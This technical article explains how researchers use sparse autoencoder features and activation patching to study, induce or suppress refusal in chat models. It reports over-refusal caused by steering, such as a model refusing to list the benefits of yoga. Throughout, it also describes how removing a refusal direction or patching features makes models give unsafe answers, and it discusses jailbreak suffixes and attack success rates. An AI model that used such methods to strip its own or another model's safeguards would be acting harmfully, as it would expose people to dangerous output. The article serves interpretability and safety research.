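# Activation Patching with Sparse Autoencoder Concepts to Induce or Suppress Refusal in Instruction-Tuned Language Models

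## Refusal, model activations and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching with sparse autoencoder concepts is a method for finding out what makes a language model refuse a request and for changing whether it refuses. As the model processes a prompt, it produces long vectors of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites such a vector as a short list of components, many of which seem to stand for concepts a person could name. In a concept patch, researchers strengthen or weaken one of those components while the model is running and check whether it starts or stops refusing.

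### How models come to refuse

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks, usually in a stock phrase that begins "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Models learn to refuse mostly in the later stages of training. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next piece of ordinary text. They then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good replies and usually also on judgements, by people or by another model, of which replies are better. These judgements shape refusal along with other behaviours. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically fine-tune on examples of refusal or penalise replies that break safety guidelines. This training acts on the model's output, and nobody writes a rule for refusing into the network, so developers don't know which internal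 computation produces the refusal.

Refusal training can fail in two ways. A jailbreak prompt, worded to get around the training, can draw a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. The model can also refuse a harmless prompt, which is called over-refusal. Prakash and colleagues point out that the two are linked in practice, because safety teams that rush to block a newly published jailbreak often tighten their filters in ways that make over-refusal worse.

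Software wraps each request to an instruction-tuned model in a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that mark whose turn it is. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. In the template for Gemma, Google's family of open models, one marker opens the user's turn before the request. After the request, a second marker closes that turn and a third opens the model's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call everything between the end of the request and the start of the reply the post-instruction tokens. These tokens matter in this research partly because they are identical for every prompt, so any difference in their activations between a harmful and a harmless prompt must come from what the model carried over from the request. They also matter because the model picks the first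 token of its reply at the last of them.

### The residual stream and the refusal direction

Nearly all of the activations in question belong to the residual stream. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, gives each token a vector and passes it up through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result. Leaving out some normalisation steps, and writing h for one token's vector at the start of a layer, the layer does this:

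h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because everything passes through this one running sum, a researcher can add or subtract a vector at an intermediate layer and then run the remaining layers as usual.

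Arditi and colleagues looked for a vector that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token. For each combination of layer and token, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. This "difference of means" gave them one candidate vector per combination. They tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it barely affected the model on harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a vector from there might only block the word "I", with which many refusals begin, and so reveal little about how the model comes to refuse.

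The winner is the refusal direction. To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the layer it came from, at all tokens. To suppress refusal, they scaled it to unit length, called it r, and projected it out at every layer and every token:

h ← h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. Subtracting (h·r)r from h reduces that extent to zero, since (h − (h·r)r)·r = h·r − h·r = 0, and leaves the part of h perpendicular to r unchanged.

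Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Projecting out the direction made them refuse far fewer and produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly changed little, but all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

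Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives separate directions for several categories of refusal and non-compliance and finds that they differ geometrically. But steering along any of them has much the same effect. Stronger steering makes the model refuse more, even on harmless prompts.

A single direction like this can control refusal, but it doesn't show which concepts it combines. Arditi and colleagues concede that theirs could just as well represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no plain name. Researchers wanted components small enough to separate the concept of a dangerous subject from the decision to refuse, so Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used SAEs in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*.

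### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The idea behind SAEs is that an activation vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a stock much larger than the number of entries in the vector. If that is roughly right, a network can learn the stock from examples. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler letters is:

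encoder: f = σ(E h + b)

decoder: ĥ = D f + c

The matrix E and the bias b turn the activation h into a much longer list of numbers f, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The matrix D and the bias c turn the list back into ĥ, an approximation of h. Written out, with dᵢ for column i of D, the decoder is a weighted sum:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

Each entry in this dictionary is a feature. Its activation fᵢ is how strongly it is present at that token, and its decoder direction dᵢ is what it contributes to the residual stream. The reconstruction ĥ is never perfect, so h = ĥ + e, where e is the error term. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for what most papers on refusal call a feature, to distinguish the learned direction from any concept it may represent.

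Training uses no labels. The SAE processes billions of activation vectors, and an optimiser adjusts E, D and the biases to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping f sparse. SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones used a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and added a penalty λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) on the total size of the activations (the L1 penalty). This penalty makes feature activations too low, a fault known as shrinkage. For example, suppose h is a times one unit-length decoder direction. The best f then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2 (or zero, if that is negative) instead of a. Shrinkage would matter for patching, which uses the activation to measure how much of a concept is present.

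Two newer designs separate which features are active from how strongly they are active. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of f at each token and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θ for each feature and zeroes any value that doesn't exceed it, leaving the others unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train the JumpReLU version with a penalty on the number of active features (L0) instead of their total size. In the example above, the penalty for an active feature is now λ regardless of its size, so the best choice is either f = a or f = 0, and the shrinkage disappears. In use, the main difference is that TopK allows the same number of features at every token, however complicated the text, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got more faithful reconstructions from JumpReLU than from TopK at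 the same sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues report that human raters found the features of both designs about equally interpretable.

SAEs are trained without concept labels, and their features are named afterwards. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a language model describe each feature from the passages on which it was most active. These descriptions are guesses, and the features themselves can vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than the older ReLU SAEs. Features also depend on dictionary size, since a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. An SAE's features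 are therefore one workable way to decompose the activations, and other ways may be as good.

The error term is not negligible either. Yeo and colleagues replaced the residual stream of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured the cross-entropy loss on replies of up to 256 tokens (the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that follow). With no features edited, the loss rose from 0.299 to between 0.424 and 0.478. Prakash and colleagues avoid this increase by adding the error term e back after they change a feature.

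### The public SAEs, and the models they come from

Few academic groups could train such SAEs themselves. Training Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Most experiments on refusal therefore use one of two public collections, either Gemma Scope or *Llama Scope*, which He, Shu and colleagues (2024) built for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind (2025) later released a successor to Gemma Scope for the newer Gemma 3 models, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

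| Collection | Models and layers | Features per SAE | Type | SAEs for the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU | 9B only, at three layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK, with a later conversion to thresholds | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, all layers | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU | a fine-tuned version of every SAE |

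The last column shows a problem for this research. Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both study the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the two older collections have no public SAEs for either model. Both groups therefore had to analyse refusal, which instruction tuning shapes, using SAEs trained on the base models, whose training text was not in chat form.

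Lieberum and colleagues sampled 1,024 replies from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on the base model and with SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The base-model SAEs raised the loss hardly more than the chat-model SAEs, but they left more of the activations' variance unexplained. The researchers tentatively suggest that instruction tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had, and adds a few chat-specific ones with little influence on next-token prediction. Refusal could easily be among those few features, so the small difference in loss is less reassuring for refusal than for the model's average behavior.

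Two checks on refusal itself partly support this. Yeo and colleagues passed the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B through the SAE and compared the output with the original. The base-model SAE gave a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the same SAE after further training on chat data gave 0.98. Measured by squared length, the first reconstruction misses about a quarter of the direction (1 − 0.86² ≈ 0.26) and the second about 4%. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, had a worse result with Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. An SAE trained on web text could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and its most relevant feature steered refusal less well than the direction did. Training a new SAE on chat data improved both the reconstruction and the steering. Both of their SAEs were trained on activations from the chat model, so the poor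 result came from the training text, not from using a base model.

Gemma Scope 2 fixes much of this problem. McDougall and colleagues take each base-model SAE and continue training it on the instruction-tuned model's replies to real user prompts. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team also says it now gives lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

### Scoring a refusal

After patching a model, an experimenter has to decide which of hundreds of replies are refusals. The simplest way is to search for set phrases. Arditi and colleagues use twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. For quick searches, they add up the probabilities of the tokens with which a given model tends to begin refusals, without generating a reply. They call the sum P and take the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which is positive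 when a refusal is more likely than not. For the Gemma and Llama models, the list contains one token, usually "I". This tracks refusal well on ordinary prompts, but "I" can also begin other replies, such as one from an edited Llama 3 70B that starts "I'm happy to help!"

Phrase matching doesn't measure harm, so Arditi and colleagues add a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to label replies as safe or unsafe. The two scores sometimes disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the same Llama model explained that the Earth is round. This reply is harmless, but phrase matching counts it as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase. An edited Qwen 72B opened by saying that it could not assist with illegal activities but then outlined the activity anyway, which phrase matching counts as a refusal.

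With concept patches a worse problem appears, because a strong patch can break the model's ability to write. Yeo and colleagues show this in an appendix, where they deliberately pushed features in Llama 3.1 8B well past the strength they used elsewhere. One harmful request got back the word "the" over and over. A request for advice on starting an illegal business produced generic advice on starting a small home business. A third, about places that buy stolen cars, got a repetitive list of used-car auction houses, two of them at the same address. None of these replies contains a refusal phrase, and by the authors' account phrase matching and Llama Guard both passed them as successful jailbreaks. (The main text of the same paper has Llama Guard erring the other way, giving low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant output. Whichever is typical, its verdict on broken text is not worth much.)

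Both groups therefore switched to the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Its instructions require the reply to carry out the specific behaviour in the request, which rules out the three replies above. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts whose replies pass. The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. For example, if a hypothetical patch tried on 100 harmful prompts produced 30 harmful answers, 30 refusals and 40 nonsensical replies, refusal would be suppressed 70% of the time according to phrase matching, but only 30% according to the HarmBench classifier. A stronger patch that produced only nonsense would score 100% with phrase matching and zero with the classifier.

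The attack success rate is not enough by itself because it counts both refusals and nonsense as failed attacks. It also does not apply to patches meant to induce refusal, where the prompts are harmless and there is no harmful behaviour to measure. A fair report separately gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, the over-refusal rate on harmless ones, the attack success rate and the share of incoherent outputs. Few papers give all four. Yeo and colleagues track incoherence indirectly, through the loss on ordinary text and the accuracy on school mathematics and science questions.

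The test set-up also affects the results. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Qwen 7B, the attack success rate on 159 HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. With the same edit, Llama 2 7B reached 22.6% with its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. Sampling error is also larger than it appears in many bar charts. The standard error of a rate p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a rate of 50% on 100 prompts, a common test size in this work, has a standard error of five percentage points.

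## What it means to patch a concept

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Concept patching is a narrower form of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains this with two prompts and three runs. The model completes the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and saves the activations from the source run. In the third run, the model processes the target prompt again, but the researcher replaces its activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to change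 the answer.

Yeo and colleagues give the example of pairing a request for the steps to build a bomb with the same request about a cake. The model begins its reply to the first with "I", as in "I am sorry", and its reply to the second with "Here". They replace an activation in the bomb run with the matching one from the cake run, then measure the probability of "Here" minus the probability of "I". The more this difference rises, the more the refusal depended on the replaced activation.

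The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied to language models. The paper uses the analogy of a drug that acts on an illness directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the illness, which makes it a mediator. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or other component corresponds to the aspirin.

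Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and this rise is the total effect of the change. An activation patch measures an indirect effect. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set that neuron to the value it has for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. Researchers can compare these results exactly because they can run the same sentence both ways, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

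Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to study how GPT models recall facts, produces the second run differently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt, then restoring activations from the clean run to see which of them bring back the right answer. The outcome depends heavily on the amount of noise, and with slightly less noise the model can sometimes recover the answer by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a second prompt instead, because the experimenter can then choose what differs between the runs and hold the rest constant.

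Copying an activation from a harmful prompt into a harmless one tests whether it is sufficient to cause a refusal, while copying from the harmless prompt into the harmful one tests whether the activation being replaced was necessary for the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda show with simple logic gates that neither result implies the other. Suppose a model refuses when either of two features is active, and a harmful prompt activates both. Adding one of them to a harmless prompt causes a refusal, but removing one from the harmful prompt changes nothing, because the other is still active. If the model instead needs both features, removing either one stops the refusal, but adding one alone does nothing. Because a feature that only works together with another also leaves the output unchanged when added alone, *PatchLens* is too quick to take an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information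 was somewhere else.

The size of a causal effect also depends on the units. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences between logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But any difference between two answers can mislead when a patch just damages the model. If the original reply was very likely to start with "I", almost any damage makes "I" less likely, and the measure Yeo and colleagues use goes up even if the patch had nothing to do with refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking each answer separately.

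A larger problem for studying refusal is that a whole activation carries everything that distinguishes the two prompts. The bomb and cake requests differ in topic as well as in how dangerous they are, so copying the cake run's activation into the bomb run transfers both differences. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches and moving to finer ones, and SAE features are among the finest units they list.

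### The concept patch

A concept patch changes the activation of one feature at one layer and one token, and leaves everything else at that point as it was. The SAE's decomposition of the residual stream vector, with the error term included, is:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + e

Now add δ to the activation of feature j and keep every other term:

h′ = f₁d₁ + … + (fⱼ + δ)dⱼ + … + c + e = h + δdⱼ

The original terms add up to h again, leaving h + δdⱼ, so patching a concept means adding a multiple of one decoder direction to the residual stream. δ is the patch strength, and if dⱼ has length 1, its magnitude is also the distance the activation moves. The encoder matters only when δ depends on the feature's current activation, for example when the researcher wants to raise that activation to a set value. Patches to several features at the same layer and token add up, in any order.

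Patching a concept leaves the rest of the activation unchanged only at the point where the patch is applied. Later layers compute with the patched activation h′ instead of the original h, and attention carries the difference to later tokens, so other features can change there too. Prakash and colleagues found that removing some features can activate others in later layers that were inactive in the original run.

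The arithmetic is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Take two features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Their activations are 2.0 and 0.5, the bias is zero and the error term is (0.1, −0.2). Then:

h = 2.0(1, 0) + 0.5(0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, −0.2) = (2.4, 0.2)

To raise the second feature from 0.5 to 2.0, set δ to 1.5:

h′ = (2.4, 0.2) + 1.5(0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 1.4)

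The first feature's activation is still listed as 2.0, but the reading along its direction, h·d₁, has risen from 2.4 to 3.3 because the two directions overlap. In general, a patch of size δ to feature j changes the reading along feature i's direction by δ(dᵢ·dⱼ), which here is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

Some overlap is unavoidable in a real SAE. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries per token, so at most 2,304 directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but the smallest Gemma Scope dictionary has about 16,000. The model's later layers receive only the vector h′, not the list of feature activations, so patching one SAE feature may change more than one concept in the model. Suppose the first feature stood for a dangerous subject and the second for an apology. A later component that measures danger along d₁ would respond as if the subject had become more dangerous, although the researcher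 changed only the apology feature. Running h′ through the encoder again might also not return 2.0 for both features.

### If the error term is dropped

Some experiments feed the edited reconstruction straight back into the model without adding the error term. The result is then:

h″ = ĥ + δdⱼ = h + δdⱼ − e

In the example, this gives (3.2, 1.6) instead of (3.3, 1.4). The researcher has now made the intended change and also removed e. Removing e has the same effect at any patch strength, so even when δ is zero, the example's activation moves from (2.4, 0.2) to (2.3, 0.4).

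*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) makes the error term optional in its formal definition but adds it back in its experiments. The main model is Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. O'Brien and colleagues also tested it with the SAE's reconstruction inserted and no feature edited. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. With the error term added back, an unedited SAE would return h exactly, so these scores presumably come from the reconstruction alone. The differences are small, but neither test involves harmful requests.

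Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, did test harmful requests on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They replaced the residual stream at one intermediate layer with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, without editing any features or adding back the error term. On about 218 plain HarmBench requests per model, the attack success rate fell from 30.9% to 16.0% overall. It fell from 29.6% to 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B but rose from 18.8% to 26.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, though this rise is less than two standard errors if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples.

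The effect also grew as the SAE discarded more. In another test on Gemma 2 9B, Saiyed and colleagues used adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an algorithm had optimised to jailbreak the original model. The suffixes worked on 77.3% of requests without an SAE, 21.2% with an SAE that kept about 310 active features per token, and 0.9% with one that kept about 11.

These figures don't show that refusals increased. Saiyed and colleagues also ran 1,500 jailbreak prompts from other collections and scored the replies in several ways. According to the HarmBench classifier, inserting the SAE lowered the average attack success rate from 23.2% to 16.0%. But the share of replies with no refusal phrase was 96.0% before and 96.9% after, so harmful answers became rarer without an increase in refusals. Replies that were off topic or of poorer quality would explain both results. The researchers hypothesise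 that the SAE acts as a bottleneck that makes attacks harder to optimise. That may well be true of the suffixes, but it can't explain the drop on plain requests, where there is no attack to optimise.

A concept-patching experiment that drops the error term needs to compare the patched model with the same model running on the unedited reconstruction. If researchers compared it with the original Gemma 2 9B in this set-up instead, a patch with a strength of zero would seem to cut the attack success rate by 28 percentage points.

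Keeping the error term e also has a drawback. Any part of the concept that the dictionary can't represent stays in e, and patching a feature doesn't change it. For example, the base-model SAE for Gemma 2 2B missed part of the refusal direction. So if a patch that keeps the error term fails to suppress refusal, refusal may still depend on the concept, and the SAE may have captured too little of it.

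### Adding, clamping, multiplying and zeroing

Researchers use several rules to set a feature's new activation. If they keep the error term, every rule gives h + δd, but the rules differ in how δ depends on the current activation f. The table gives δ for the second feature at the example token, where f is 0.5, and at two other tokens, one where the feature is inactive and one where it is already strong.

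| Rule | δ in general | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clamp at 2.0 | 2.0 − f | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Multiply by 4 | 3f | 0 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Zero-ablate | −f | 0 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

At f = 0.5, the first three rules all produce (3.3, 1.4), but at other tokens their results differ. Clamping turns the feature on everywhere, even where the text is unrelated to the concept. It can also weaken a feature it was meant to strengthen, if the feature was already above the chosen value. O'Brien and colleagues clamp a refusal feature in their main experiments, so it is equally active whether the user asks about explosives or algebra.

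Multiplying a feature's activation has no effect where the feature is inactive, so it spares harmless prompts only if the feature is inactive on them. When O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the same feature by 100, the model refused safe prompts slightly more often and its general performance stayed intact. With factors above 500, its accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply. The feature must therefore have been faintly active on ordinary exam questions, and a large enough factor made that activation strong.

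Yeo and colleagues suppress refusal by multiplying features by a negative number. In the example, a factor of −1 changes the second activation from 0.5 to −0.5, so δ is −1.0 and h moves to (1.8, −0.6). A JumpReLU SAE never produces a negative activation, so this edit goes further than removing the concept and pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction.

Zero-ablation removes a feature without putting anything in its place. Zero-ablating the second feature gives (2.1, −0.2), whereas zero-ablating the whole activation would give (0, 0) and erase all the information it held. Heimersheim and Nanda object to zeroing ordinary activations because zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled. Their objection is weaker for SAE features because most of them are zero on any given token.

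Zero-ablating a feature is also a smaller edit than projecting out its direction, the method Arditi and colleagues used to remove the refusal direction. In the example, the component of h along d₂ is 1.6, of which 0.5 comes from the second feature, 1.2 from the first feature's overlap with it, and −0.1 from the error term. Projecting out d₂ removes the full 1.6 and gives (1.44, −1.08), while zero-ablation removes only 0.5 and leaves 1.1. The two edits are the same only if the other contributions along d₂ sum to zero. When removing a refusal direction works better than removing a few refusal features, part of the reason may be that projection removes more.

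Adding a dense steering vector, such as a difference of means, usually changes many features at once. For example, the vector (1.6, 0.8) is d₁ + d₂, so adding it to h gives (4.0, 1.0), the same result as raising both features by 1. A dense vector matches a single concept patch only if it points along one decoder direction. A real steering vector is likely to be a mixture of many features, plus a part that the dictionary can't represent.

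### Copied values and chosen values

A researcher can also take the new activation from a second prompt, as in ordinary activation patching. Suppose the second prompt has feature activations of 1.0 and 2.0 at the matching token and, for simplicity, no error. Replacing the whole activation gives the second prompt's residual stream at that token, (2.2, 1.6). Copying only the second feature gives (3.3, 1.4), the same as clamping it at 2.0. Copying both features but keeping the original error term gives (2.3, 1.4). Copying every feature in the dictionary therefore does not match a full replacement unless the researcher also copies the error term.

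Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, copy something slightly different. They use the SAE's decoder directions but not its feature activations. For a direction v of length 1, they remove the current reading along v and put in the reading from the second prompt:

h ← h − (h·v)v + (h₂·v)v

Here h₂ is the second prompt's activation. With v = d₂, the reading goes from 1.6 to 2.6, so the activation moves by 1.0 along d₂ and becomes (3.0, 1.0). Copying the feature activation moved it by 1.5. The amounts differ mostly because the first feature is weaker in the second prompt and so adds less to the reading along d₂. Two studies could therefore patch "the same feature" between the same two prompts and move the activation by different amounts.

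Overlap between directions also makes it harder to patch along several at once with this method, because setting the reading along one changes the reading along another. Kumar and Ahuja deal with this by first converting the chosen directions into perpendicular ones that span the same space. In the two-dimensional example, patching along both directions would then replace the entire activation and give (2.2, 1.6).

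Kumar and Ahuja use "patching" only for edits that copy values from a second prompt. They use "steering" for adding a scaled direction, typically at many or all tokens. O'Brien and colleagues use "feature steering" for clamping, which sets a feature to a fixed value. At a single token, copying a value of 2.0 from a second prompt and clamping the feature to 2.0 are the same edit. Over a whole prompt, the two methods usually differ because copied values vary from token to token and are often zero, while a clamped value is constant.

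Copied values are also ones that the model reaches on real text. Kumar and Ahuja therefore prefer copying to steering, which can push activations outside their normal range and produce nonsense if the scale is too large. Copying makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The vector (3.3, 1.4) combines the second prompt's value for one feature with the first prompt's value for the other, and neither prompt produced that combination.

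Copying a value measures an indirect effect in the sense of Vig and colleagues, which is how much of the difference between two particular prompts passes through the feature. Choosing a value shows what the model would do if the feature were that strong, whether or not any prompt makes it so. Suppose clamping the second feature at 2.0 makes the model refuse a harmless request, but the feature reaches at most 0.8 on real harmful requests. Copying 0.8 would move h to (2.58, 0.44), which might not be enough to change the reply. The clamp would then show that the feature can cause refusal, but not whether it is what makes the model refuse harmful requests.

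## How the features to patch are chosen

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries hold about 16,000 features for each layer, which gives more than 400,000 candidates for patching refusal in that model. The direct way to test a candidate is to patch it and see whether the model's replies change, but doing this for every feature on hundreds of prompts would take too much compute. Researchers therefore rank the features by a score that is quick to compute, and patch only those near the top. Features that affect refusal but rank low on the chosen score are never tested, so they are missing from the results.

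### Written labels

O'Brien and colleagues decided against searching Neuronpedia for labels such as "refusal" or "apology", though this would be the quickest way to make a shortlist. Their reason was that earlier work had found that labels describe the contexts in which a feature is active but can fail to predict the effect of changing its activation. The passages a label is based on don't show what the feature adds to the residual stream or how that affects later layers.

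A label search could miss much of what Yeo and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B using a method described below. Nobody looking for refusal would have picked the feature labeled "references to advertising and promotional content" or the one labeled "phrases related to safety and expertise in produce use". The link to refusal is clearer in the passages that most strongly activated features in this group, which include warnings to proceed with caution and advice to leave a job to a specialist. Yeo and colleagues recommend establishing a feature's effect by intervention before asking whether its label is plausible.

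Better labels help somewhat. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the language model's guesses with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, had put on their own posts. For each pair of a feature and a tag, Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the share of tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag. Their score combines precision (how often an active feature goes with the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts activate the feature), so a feature for a much broader or narrower topic scores badly. Features labelled this way steered Gemma 2 9B towards their topics almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but less well than asking for the topic in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen had first discarded features with almost no measurable effect on the output, so they didn't rely on the labels alone. The tags cover topics,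 whereas refusal is something the model does, so the equivalent data for refusal would be the model's own replies.

### One typical refusal

O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a petrol bomb and listed the SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. Fewer than 100 of the 24,576 features met this condition. They then clamped these candidates one at a time at a high value, ran the model on 250 prompts sampled from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, and looked for features that made the model refuse more of the unsafe ones. Testing 100 candidates this way takes 25,000 replies, while testing every feature would have taken about six million.

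The method uses activity during the refusal only to shortlist features, then ranks them by the effects of patching them, which is its great advantage. Many of the shortlisted features presumably related to grammar or punctuation, and patching could rule these out. The filter's weakness is that it excludes any feature that is active while the model reads the request but not while it writes the reply, and any feature that matters only for other kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this on the assumption that a small number of features is mostly responsible for every refusal. They found five that raised the refusal rate and used the strongest and most consistent one in their main experiments. This shows that the shortlist contained useful features, but not how many it left out.

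### Harmful prompts against harmless ones

A broader approach compares activations over two sets of prompts. The simplest score for feature i is the difference between its average activations:

sᵢ = (average fᵢ on harmful prompts) − (average fᵢ on harmless prompts)

A feature has a separate activation at each token, so the researcher must reduce these activations to one number per prompt. Yeo and colleagues took the highest activation in the prompt, because averaging over tokens selected features with much less effect on refusal.

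This score is high for any feature that separates the two sets, whether or not the feature has to do with harm. Yeo and colleagues used it as a baseline and found that it often selected irrelevant features. Patching its top 20 features in Gemma 2 2B cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.2% to 23.2%, while patching the 20 from their own method lowered it by about two points.

Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, add a term for consistency. They ran Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, paired them up, and scored the 65,536 features of one layer:

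score = |d| / (largest |d|) + 0.5 × (1 − v)

Here d is the feature's normalised difference in activation between the two prompts of a pair, and v is its variance, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A feature scores well if the difference is large and varies little. The published details are not entirely consistent, however. The normalisation puts d between 0 and 1, but the method relies on its sign. The highest possible score is 1.5, but a feature supposedly needs more than 1.7 to be tested.

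A bigger problem is that the two prompts in each pair are unrelated. The harmful prompts come from a benchmark of policy violations and the harmless ones from a set of everyday requests written by a language model, so they can differ in topic, length and style as well as in harmfulness. The score also doesn't show whether a feature pushes the reply toward refusal or away from it. Bhargav and Zhu weaken features that are more active on harmful prompts to make the model safer, and weakening their top feature did raise the model's safety score. Yeo and colleagues weaken features of harmful subjects to reduce refusal, because in their models those features help trigger it.

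Some methods count how often a feature is active and ignore how strongly. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measures how much a feature's being on or off reveals about which dataset a text came from. If the feature is active with probability p in one dataset and q in the other, the information is:

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

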